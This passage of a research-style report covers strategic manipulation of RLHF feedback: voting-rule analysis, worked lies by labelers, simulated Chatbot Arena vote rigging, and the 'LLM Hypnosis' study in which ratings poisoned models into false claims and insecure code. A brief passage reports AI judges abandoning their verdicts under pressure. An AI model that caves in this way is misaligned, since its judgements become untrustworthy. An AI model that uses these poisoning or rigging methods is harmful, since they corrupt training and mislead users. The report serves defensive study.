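Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They argue that firms train models for their own purposes, and that the people who supply the data may legitimately use it for theirs. One person among millions has almost no influence, but people can gain some by coordinating. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner make a similar case for little-known musicians. In their tests of the Deezer model, 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations.

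The methods work equally well whatever a group's motive. The bound does not depend on why the group wants its label, and planting a signal closely resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars could use the playlist strategy to become more dominant, and that one person with many playlists could use it without any fans. Groups could also try to rig the public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes.

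A group's success may harm people outside it who had no say. Xiao and colleagues warn that fan campaigns can crowd out public debate and make people trust platforms less. The harm varies widely. The simulated playlist campaign did little harm to other listeners, and in Fedorova and colleagues' model nobody is worse off, but Weibo's users saw celebrities where they might have seen important news.

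The argument from voice is therefore most convincing when a group corrects a recommender's neglect with little harm to others. It is weaker when groups compete for limited attention, because the best organised will tend to win, and they may already be the most visible. A platform can't easily stop one kind of campaign and allow the other by looking for coordination, because a filter that discounted coordinated activity would affect both the readers who boost neglected authors and the fans who leave a song playing on mute.

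## Why does standard training on human reports reward exaggeration?

A labeler who compares two chatbot answers can exaggerate even though they can only say which answer is better, not by how much. Developers turn thousands of these choices into scores and then train the model to produce whatever scores highest, so a labeler who wants one answer to win can help it by lying about other pairs.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

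Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers fit one reward model to everybody's pooled comparisons, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of labelers who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. With three answers, this is equivalent to adding up points from each labeler's ranking, with 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last.

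The reason lies in how the fit works. Let $r_y$ be the score of answer $y$, and let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats one that scores $t$ less. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),$$

where $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of labels that prefer $y$ to $z$. The left side adds up the wins that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the wins that labelers gave it. If the two sides differed, changing $r_y$ would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), who give a short proof of this kind in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo.

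The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to score answers that nobody has compared, so their rankings only approximate the Borda ranking. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely matched the Borda counts.

### A lie about a third answer

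Suppose five labelers compare every pair of three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If B's two supporters instead report B, C, A, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

The two liars give false labels only when comparing A with C, where they mark C as better. A still beats B by three to two. The reward model nevertheless scores B about 0.31 higher than A, which implies that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, when only 40% said so. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it can't represent both A's narrow wins over B and C and B's unanimous win over C.

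The third answer lets labelers express how strong their preference is. Labelers who rank A just below B give it one point fewer than if they ranked it first, and those who also rank it below C give it two fewer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists already knew that Borda count can reward such misreports. If the labelers had been evenly split between A and B, and all of them had ranked their favorite's main rival last, C would have tied for first place although everyone likes it least.

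One liar would only have produced a tie between A and B. But chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer, and each version counts separately. If there are two versions of C, both at the bottom of every honest ranking, A beats B by 13 points to 12. A single labeler who moves A from second place to last takes 2 points from it, so B wins. Halpern and colleagues discuss near-copies as a source of arbitrary changes in rewards, but in this example near-copies also make a lie more powerful.

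Exaggeration isn't always selfish or harmful. Borda count reflects how many labelers prefer an answer, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though it matters greatly to the students who need it.

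In a numerical example from the same paper, 60% of people value answer D at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Answer E is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values answer F at 2. D has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but E wins the Borda count because it beats F so often. If just over a sixth of D's supporters falsely claimed to prefer F to E, D would win, and people would be better off on average.

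### When the rule isn't Borda

Small changes in how developers handle the labels can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before they fit the reward model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Under this rule, a lie matters only if it changes the result of a majority vote. In the example with five labelers, A would win despite the lie because it would still beat both rivals by three to two.

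*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another exception, a theorem that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison. This doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because that person alone decides the result for the pair. Suppose honest labels would favor A over both B and C, and B over C. One false label for C over A gives each answer one win, so all three get the same score.

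### The search for the highest score

The lie in the five-labeler example has a cost, because it helps C, the answer that the liars like least. Whether they have to bear this cost depends on how hard developers then train the language model on the fitted scores. In the idealised version of this step that Halpern and colleagues describe, the finished model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r_y},$$

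where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before this training and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes that the three answers were equally likely at first. (C never wins an honest comparison, so its honest score is treated as infinitely low.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points, honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Borda points, after the lie | 6 | 7 | 2 |
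| Share of answers, honest, $\beta=1$ | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of answers, after the lie, $\beta=1$ | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Share of answers, honest, $\beta=10$ | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Share of answers, after the lie, $\beta=10$ | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Training harder on the scores makes lying less risky and more rewarding. With weak training, the liars get B more often but must also put up with C in 11% of answers. With strong training, C almost disappears and B rises from 2% of answers to 95%.

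*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) supports this diagnosis. It shows that pooled RLHF can be equivalent, in its average effects, to picking one labeler at random and letting that person decide everything. Such a lottery is strategyproof, because a labeler's report matters only if they are picked, and a labeler who is picked does best by reporting truthfully. The equivalence requires that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, that each label shows only which option the labeler prefers, and that every labeler has the same share of the labels on every kind of question.

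The model in this result also does less than a chatbot. It only chooses between two given options, with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, and doesn't search for the best possible answer. In the five-labeler example, a false label for C over A would then make the model choose C a little more often and A a little less, without helping B, so B's supporters would have no reason to lie.

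### One labeler against ten

Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then search for a model that serves the whole group. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can also manipulate two of these methods, even when there is enough data to estimate every reported preference perfectly.

Their example for a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the sum of utilities, has two labelers and two answers. Suppose that one answer scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, and the other scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. One labeler values only detail and the other only warmth. If both are honest, the balanced answer wins because its total utility is 1 and the detailed answer's is 0.75. But if the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported utility for the balanced answer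 drops to 0. Its total falls to 0.5, so the detailed answer wins. The liar's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while true social welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

The same lie can defeat MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. If the other labeler cares equally about detail and warmth, honest reports again produce the balanced answer. The lie makes the first labeler seem worst off under that answer, so the method switches to the detailed one.

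The paper's worst case shows how much damage one person can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare. Suppose eleven people label answers that have three features: accuracy, praise for a football club, and length. Ten care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about praise for the club, each with a weight of 1. The method accepts weights of up to 10.

| | Accuracy | Praise for the club | Length |
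|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, answer 1 has a total utility of 9.90 and answer 2 has 0.10. The eleventh labeler can't win by exaggerating their love of the club, because even the maximum weight of 10 would raise answer 2's total only to 1. So they claim to care only about length, with a weight of 10. Answer 2 now appears to be worth 9.95, just enough to beat answer 1. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1, and the other ten lose all their utility. Reducing the praise in answer 2 further, and adjusting the other numbers slightly, brings true welfare as close to zero as one likes.

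The method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a labeler chooses, so the labeler doesn't have to state a weight of 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a weight of 1 on accuracy has about a 73% chance of picking an answer that is one unit more accurate. For someone with a weight of 10 on length, the chance of picking an answer that is one unit longer is more than 99.99%. The liar can therefore exaggerate by choosing the longer answer every time, while honest labelers have less influence because they choose less consistently.

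Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction works for any number of labelers, but it isn't a typical case. It needs an answer that is rich in a feature nobody cares about and honest people whose preferences are weak compared with the strongest claim the method accepts. If each of the ten had cared about accuracy with a weight of 10, answer 1 would have totaled 99 and the lie would have failed. As the number of labelers grows, the construction makes each honest person's preference weaker, so that together they still count for no more than one liar. It proves that having many labelers doesn't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show that one liar can usually defeat them.

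### Exaggerated demonstrations

Robots that learn from several people's demonstrations can have the same flaw. Fickinger and colleagues study *feature matching*, a common method in which the robot fits a single reward to everyone's demonstrations. At the best fit, the predicted behaviour has the same features, on average, as the demonstrations. The method in effect averages the demonstrations, as the speaker in the earlier example averages the reported volumes.

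Suppose two people each show a robot how to spend an hour cleaning a house. One of them spends 20 minutes on the kitchen. The other would like the robot to spend 35 minutes there. An honest demonstration would give an average of 27.5 minutes, so the second person spends 50 minutes on the kitchen, and the average becomes 35. With $N$ people, the general formula is

$$\phi(\tau_i)=N\phi_i^*-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

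where $\phi(\tau_j)$ lists the features of person $j$'s demonstration and $\phi_i^*$ lists the features that person $i$ wants the robot's behaviour to have.

The formula's target may be impossible to demonstrate. If the first person had spent only 5 minutes on the kitchen, the second would need to spend 65 minutes of a one-hour demonstration there. A real demonstration also has many features, and a robot's surroundings limit how they can be combined. Fickinger and colleagues therefore look for the possible demonstration whose features are closest to the target. They treat this as a least-squares problem whose unknowns are how often the demonstrator takes each action in each place at each moment. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

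Some researchers had hoped that profitable lies would be too hard to work out in practice. Computational difficulty is one possible defence against manipulation in voting, but it does not protect feature matching, although the demonstrator still needs to know what the others did.

The researchers tried the method on the earlier simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares, with routes of 40 steps. The program found a strategic route very quickly. The false demonstration changed both the reward that the robot inferred and the route it then took, and the two people's combined reward was significantly lower than when the second person was honest. An earlier version of the work more cautiously describes the program's routes as approximate best responses. Getting close to the desired features does not guarantee the best result, so the least-squares solution may miss an even better lie.

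### What real labelers know and want

The examples assume people who understand the rule, know what others reported and care about the finished model. Few labelers fit this description. Some of the ways real labelers differ from it reduce what they could gain by lying, but others only make the gain harder to notice.

Not knowing the rule mostly hides the incentive to lie from labelers rather than removing it, since the false labels for C would work equally well if B's supporters had never heard of Borda count. Not knowing the other reports deters lying more, because a lie that helps in one case can backfire in another. Suppose B's two supporters faced two people who ranked C, A, B and one who ranked A, C, B. An honest vote would give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. If B's supporters again put A last, C would win with 7 points, their worst result. A labeler who can't tell these cases apart has less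 reason to lie. An and Du also note that a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and that the model changes while developers collect data, so the labeler may not know which answers are the main rivals.

People can overstate the strength of their preferences without knowing what others will report. If a method accurately estimates the utilities implied by each person's reports and maximises their sum, someone who claims to feel ten times as strongly about everything can't lose by it. If the exaggeration changes the result, the new result is one they like at least as much. To exaggerate, they only have to answer every comparison consistently, which also looks like conscientious work.

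Labelers who rarely see the finished model can't learn by trial and error which lies work, and this also hides the incentive to exaggerate. They have that incentive only if they care about the result. A contractor who will never use the chatbot may not care, while a user who rates answers in their own conversations is more likely to. The labelers without settled views whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe have nothing to misreport, but their answers may largely cancel out, which leaves more influence to the few who do have firm views.

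There is some evidence that labelers consider more than the two options in front of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. This shows that a label can depend on what the labeler expects the agent to be able to do, though it doesn't show that anyone lied.

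Having many labelers weakens each one's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose 600 people rank A, B, C and 400 rank B, A, C, with two points for first place, one for second and none for last. A leads by 200 points. Each of B's supporters can take away only one point by putting A last, so 201 of them have to lie before B wins. One person's lie wouldn't change the winner, and a group would have to coordinate and overcome free riding, as other collectives do.

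But the total number of labelers can be misleading. Halpern and colleagues stress that human feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons and comes from a small share of the people the model will serve. A project with thousands of labelers may have only five who compared answers about a particular local election. The reward model also learns from labels on similar questions, but if there are few of those, each of the five has far more influence than the project's size suggests.

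## What evidence is there of strategic feedback to language models?

Most paid labelers gain more by finishing quickly than by changing a chatbot's opinions, and most of their documented misconduct fits that motive. The evidence that people could deliberately steer a ranking or a model comes mainly from simulations.

### Paid labelers who cut corners

Scale AI hires contractors to label data and write examples for AI developers. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale project for Google whose contributors were supposed to be specialists in their fields. Landymore summarises the investigation in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning, and many were paid anyway. Some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN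 to hide their location.

One former manager recalled that Scale once moved 800 spammers into a single team. We can't tell from this account what share of the labels was bad. A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers.

Other leaked files suggest that Scale knew it had cheats but couldn't always tell who they were. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, public spreadsheets labelled some contractors as "cheating", while other files listed people it had "mistakenly banned". Some of Scale's defences were crude. In memos found by *Inc.*, it told staff to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan.

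More recent evidence about OpenAI comes from *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. The contractors are forbidden to use AI tools for their work, and two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of the three, said that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

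This is good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how common it is. One contractor said employers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even a few hundred offenders would be a small share.

Detecting labelers' use of AI takes some guesswork. Scale advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect AI-written text. Under the rules for OpenAI's projects, reviewers may not use such programs, which are considered unreliable, and should instead judge the overall pattern of a labeler's work. Warning signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A labeler who only has to pick the better of two answers may leave no text to examine, and can easily avoid seeming too fast by waiting a minute before clicking.

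Labelers who click at random weaken the preferences a model learns from the other labelers, while those who copy from a chatbot add the chatbot's preferences. In the earlier example, labelers chose answer A over answer B in 75 of 100 comparisons, which gave a gap of 1.10 between the scores. If a fifth of the labelers had picked at random, A would have won about 70 times and the gap would have been 0.85. If that fifth had instead asked a chatbot that always favoured A, A would have won 80 times and the gap would have been 1.39. Some of OpenAI's contractors check that ChatGPT's answers aren't too flattering. If they leave that judgement to a chatbot, OpenAI gets the chatbot's judgements instead of theirs.

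Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies and sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. They wanted to sabotage the training, but had no particular views that they wanted a model to adopt. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. If a fifth of the labelers in the example had reversed their honest choices, A would have won only 65 times, so a reversed label does twice as much damage as a random one. But this is one anonymous person's account, and they doubted that the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of others were rating answers too.

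### Votes on a public leaderboard

Companies that sell chatbots have a clearer reason to want false feedback. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, as developers do with labelers' comparisons. A high rank is good publicity, so a company or its admirers could gain by voting for its model even when the other model's answer is better.

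Hiding the names may not prevent this, because models can be identified by the words they use. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used a simple classifier to compare the words in models' answers. Given a suitable prompt, it could tell whether an answer came from a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested.

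The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the leaderboard built from past votes. The attacker voted only when the classifier detected the target model, and always voted for that model. The table gives some of the results.

| Target model's move | Votes for the target | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| from 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
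| from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper's main figure is roughly a thousand votes, but the number of prompts is a better measure of the attacker's work. With about 130 models on the leaderboard, each appears in about one battle in 65, so the attacker has to send dozens of prompts for each useful vote. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they started with fewer votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can improve a model's rank even by voting in battles that don't include it. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. For example, if the target model is just behind a rival, a vote for another model over the rival helps the target.

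Their simulation used about 1.7 million past votes. When the attacker knew which models were in each battle, 20,000 rigged votes, cast whether or not the target model was competing, raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only in the target's battles raised it by about four. The broader strategy still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared, and 100,000 votes from other users reduced the strategy's gains by only about one place. In a more realistic test, with 25 models that the attacker had to identify from their answers, the average gain was three to five places.

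Min and colleagues write that rigging only hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. In their main test, each place gained took about 2,000 votes, so the lower figure probably applies to the easiest gains. The lower figure also can't be compared directly with Huang and colleagues' thousand votes, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters.

Neither team cast rigged votes on the real site. Both warned Arena in 2024, and some of its developers worked with Huang and colleagues on defences. Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on how much each person could do and checks for suspicious users, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. It then began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots.

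These measures work mainly by making an attack expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences, nearly all of it to build the classifier. If Arena ignored repeated prompts, an attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20, and moving a model from second place to first would cost about $99,000. But a company promoting its own model has the most to gain from an attack and could avoid much of this expense. It can identify its model more easily than other attackers can, by recording every answer the model gives and looking for matches on Arena.

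Checks on voting patterns are easier to evade. An attacker can use the public rankings to vote like an ordinary visitor in battles that don't involve the target model. Arena could catch such attackers by publishing slightly altered rankings, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for models that were unlikely to win based on past results. Their best attacks still raised the target six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard votes from honest people with unusual tastes.

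The stakes have risen since these studies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In November 2026 Arena was still inviting the public to vote on chatbots, image models and code models.

### One user's ratings

Some developers train their chatbots on users' ratings, so a rating may change the chatbot itself, whereas a vote on Arena changes a ranking. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether a single user could teach a model something false in this way. In their scenario, the user can write prompts and rate the answers up or down, but can't write the answers. The user gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time, and gives those answers a thumbs up.

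The researchers simulated this feedback and used it to train small open models with about 7 billion parameters. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest were ordinary feedback. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

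The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. After the standard 200 examples, 60% of the model's solutions contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily make a model use an existing ability more often than teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

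The size of the effect also depended on the training method. These results come from KTO, which learns from separate ratings of good and bad answers. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was far smaller, at about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper calls it comparable.

Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With only 100 false examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary examples were about other subjects and hardly any contradicted the attacker. The freelancers who put a rare symbol in their résumés had the same advantage.

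People who can write training examples have more power over a model than people who can only rate them. When the researchers inserted false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open-ended ones. Some paid contractors both write and rate answers, so they may have more of this power than ordinary users do.

These experiments show what could happen to a developer that trains on unfiltered ratings. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test, and the experiments don't show that anyone has attacked a public chatbot this way.

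### Labels without a settled preference

Strange labels can come from people who are neither strategic nor in a hurry. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the labeler with three different opinions of a polite "Hello", compared ratings that the same person had given to identical or very similar material in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. Strategy is unlikely to explain why one person gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and the lowest possible rating to a reworded version.

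In 44 of the cases, the labeler had given different ratings to the same exchange. The researchers judged that 25 of these involved material on which nobody would have a real preference, such as a greeting. In another 14, the labeler seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These are judgements about what people were thinking, so the exact split is uncertain.

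Such inconsistency can skew the overall results. In the dataset on harm, the more consistent half of the labelers gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who saw a difference of that size between two groups might suspect a campaign for a stricter or more permissive model, although nothing in the data suggests one.

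The shift doesn't prove that the consistent labelers are right, either. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves much, so filtering for consistency may favour severe labelers over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that labelers' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different people.

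*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers recognise their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

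Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker evidence that participants lacked preferences than it first appears, because the page showed only one answer and they had to notice the swap from memory. People can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose even if they had a good reason for choosing it. Some participants didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The study does show that labelers' explanations are a poor way to find liars, since honest people can also give plausible reasons for choices they never made.

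Replacing people with AI judges would bring a different problem. Wu asked language models to compare answers and then pressured them to change their verdicts. Across the 13 models with clean results, the median rate of changed verdicts was 91%.

### Why a coordinated campaign could go unnoticed

None of the cases above involves labelers who worked together to give a model particular values. Tay, the Twitter chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks, comes closest. But the pranksters were members of the public, and anybody on Twitter could see the result.

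Paid labelers could coordinate more quietly. Cox describes Slack channels where OpenAI's contractors ask one another for advice. If a group of labelers agreed on how to answer certain questions, they would pass checks for consistency and for agreement with one another.

Overall measures of quality probably wouldn't reveal the group. Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in a training set and found that the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Suppose 2% of a project's comparisons are about politics and a group supplies a quarter of those, or 0.5% of all the labels. If honest labelers prefer a neutral answer to a partisan one by 55% to 45%, and the group always chooses the partisan one, the neutral answer's share falls to about 41%. The group would then have reversed the result on politics with a twentieth as many false labels as in Wu's test.

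A group could do even more damage by targeting pairs of answers with similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were closest, the reward model lost nearly all of its useful signal. Reversing the same number of labels where the scores were furthest apart left most of it intact. Testing the finished chatbot may do little to reveal such damage, since Hillel and colleagues' models did about as well on a general knowledge test after learning false claims as before.

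More sensitive statistical tests did detect Wu's 10% corruption. They require several separately trained reward models or a set of labels the developer knows are clean, and few projects have either. A campaign on one subject also differs from random errors, so a developer would have to examine that subject separately to have much chance of finding the campaign.

Even then, the developer would struggle to show that anyone had lied. Many political questions have no agreed answer, and people who sincerely share a view may choose the same labels as people who have agreed to fake one. Messages between the labelers could reveal whether they had lied, but outsiders seldom see those messages or the labels themselves. The misconduct at Scale and on OpenAI's projects became public because reporters obtained internal documents and workers talked.

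## Can any learning rule make honesty the best choice for everyone?

A developer who can't identify liars might look for a strategyproof rule, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to lie. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost no such rule exists for elections. Their result, called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, covers rules that ask each voter to rank the options and then pick one without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order, every strategyproof rule of this kind is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking decides the outcome, or a duple, which can only pick from at most two options fixed in advance.

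A *dictatorship* always picks the same person's favourite option. It is strategyproof because that person gets whatever they ask for and nobody else's report matters. A *duple* chooses only between two fixed options, even if people would prefer others. A majority vote between the two is strategyproof because voting for the one you like less can only help it win.

### Three colleagues and a chatbot

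Ana, Ben and Chloe share a chatbot at work. A learner asks each of them to rank three styles and then picks one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | brief | chatty | formal |
| Ben | chatty | formal | brief |
| Chloe | formal | brief | chatty |

The argument assumes only that the learner picks any style that two of the three people put first. Here all three first choices differ, so the assumption allows any pick. If the learner picks brief, Ben gets his last choice. He can do better by claiming that formal is his favourite, because formal then has two first places and wins. If the learner picks chatty, Chloe can gain in the same way by putting brief first. If it picks formal, Ana can gain by putting chatty first. So any rule that respects a majority of first choices rewards a lie in this case, however it uses the rest of the rankings.

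A dictatorship avoids the problem by ignoring majorities, and a duple avoids it by ruling out one of the styles in advance. The theorem is more general than the example because it doesn't assume that the rule respects majorities. But it only guarantees that somebody can gain by lying for at least one combination of preferences. For many other combinations, honesty may be everyone's best choice.

Asking people for something other than a ranking doesn't help. Gibbard's 1973 proof relies on a more general result about *game forms*, in which people can send any kind of message and the messages together determine the outcome. Only a trivial game form gives everyone a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. This result matters more for systems that learn preferences than the theorem about rankings does, because clicks and demonstrations are messages too.

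### Leaving the choice to chance

Slightly more rules are strategyproof if they can use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. He called a rule *unilateral* if only one person's report can affect the outcome, and proved that any strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral or duple. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended this result from rankings to other kinds of messages, as long as there are finitely many people, messages and options.

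One such lottery draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Another, often called *random dictatorship*, draws one person at random and picks their favourite option. A developer could draw one labeler at random and train the model on that person's reports alone. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a report counts only if the lottery draws the person who made it.

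The drawback of random dictatorship is that it can exclude a compromise everyone would prefer. Suppose half of the labelers value long answers at 1 and short ones at 0, the other half do the reverse, and everybody values a medium answer at 0.9. Under random dictatorship, each labeler has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. They would all prefer a guaranteed medium answer, but the rule never picks it because it is nobody's favourite.

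Gibbard showed that this flaw is hard to avoid. A strategyproof rule for three or more options that never picks an option when everyone prefers another must be a lottery over dictators. If it also never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different lottery, it must be a plain dictatorship. He considered strategyproof rules "grossly defective" as a way for communities to make decisions. Conitzer and Walsh are slightly less critical in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, where they call some of the lotteries "perhaps not entirely unreasonable".

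### Demonstrations as votes

Fickinger and colleagues applied these theorems to robots that learn from several people. In the simplest case, each person demonstrates by choosing one action, and the robot then chooses one for everybody. Fickinger and colleagues observe that even this case is an election, except that voters also experience the action they vote for.

Longer demonstrations require the version for game forms. If a robot's world has finitely many places and actions, and a demonstration has a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many possible demonstrations. The learner is a game form, whatever inference it does, because it turns one demonstration from each person into a route for the robot or a probability for each route. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that if everyone always has a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do, the learner must be a lottery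 over unilateral rules and duples. In the house-cleaning example, the robot would have to follow one person's wishes about the kitchen, or choose between two cleaning routines that stay the same whatever people demonstrate.

This argument leaves out what people gain or lose from the demonstration itself. It also doesn't measure how much worse off people are under the rules that remain.

### The 1/k bound

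Kleine Buening and colleagues supply such a measure for RLHF. They show how to turn any RLHF method into a voting rule:

1. Each candidate in the election becomes an answer that the model could give. The answers share no features, so a labeler can value each one separately.
2. Each voter becomes a labeler, who values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing, in the order of the voter's ranking.
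3. The RLHF method learns from these labelers, and the answer that it settles on wins the election.

If no labeler can gain by lying, no voter can either. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must therefore be a dictatorship, where one person decides the outcome, or a duple, where only two fixed options can ever win, and both can do very badly.

Suppose one of ten labelers is the dictator. The dictator values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The method picks A, for a total utility of 1, when B would have given 9.99. As the dictator's value for B approaches 1, the method's share of the best possible welfare falls toward a tenth. A duple can do even worse, with total utility close to zero, if everyone likes the same two answers and the duple only chooses between two others.

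So with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare. That limit is 50% for 2 labelers, 10% for 10 and 1% for 100.

More data doesn't improve these figures, because it only helps estimate labelers' reported preferences, which the proof already assumes are known exactly. The loss arises because a dictatorship has to ignore nearly all of those reports to keep labelers honest, and it would arise even if nobody would have lied. The pooled methods in the earlier examples can find the best answer when everyone is honest, but one liar may ruin the result. A developer who expects very few lies could reasonably prefer a pooled method despite that risk.

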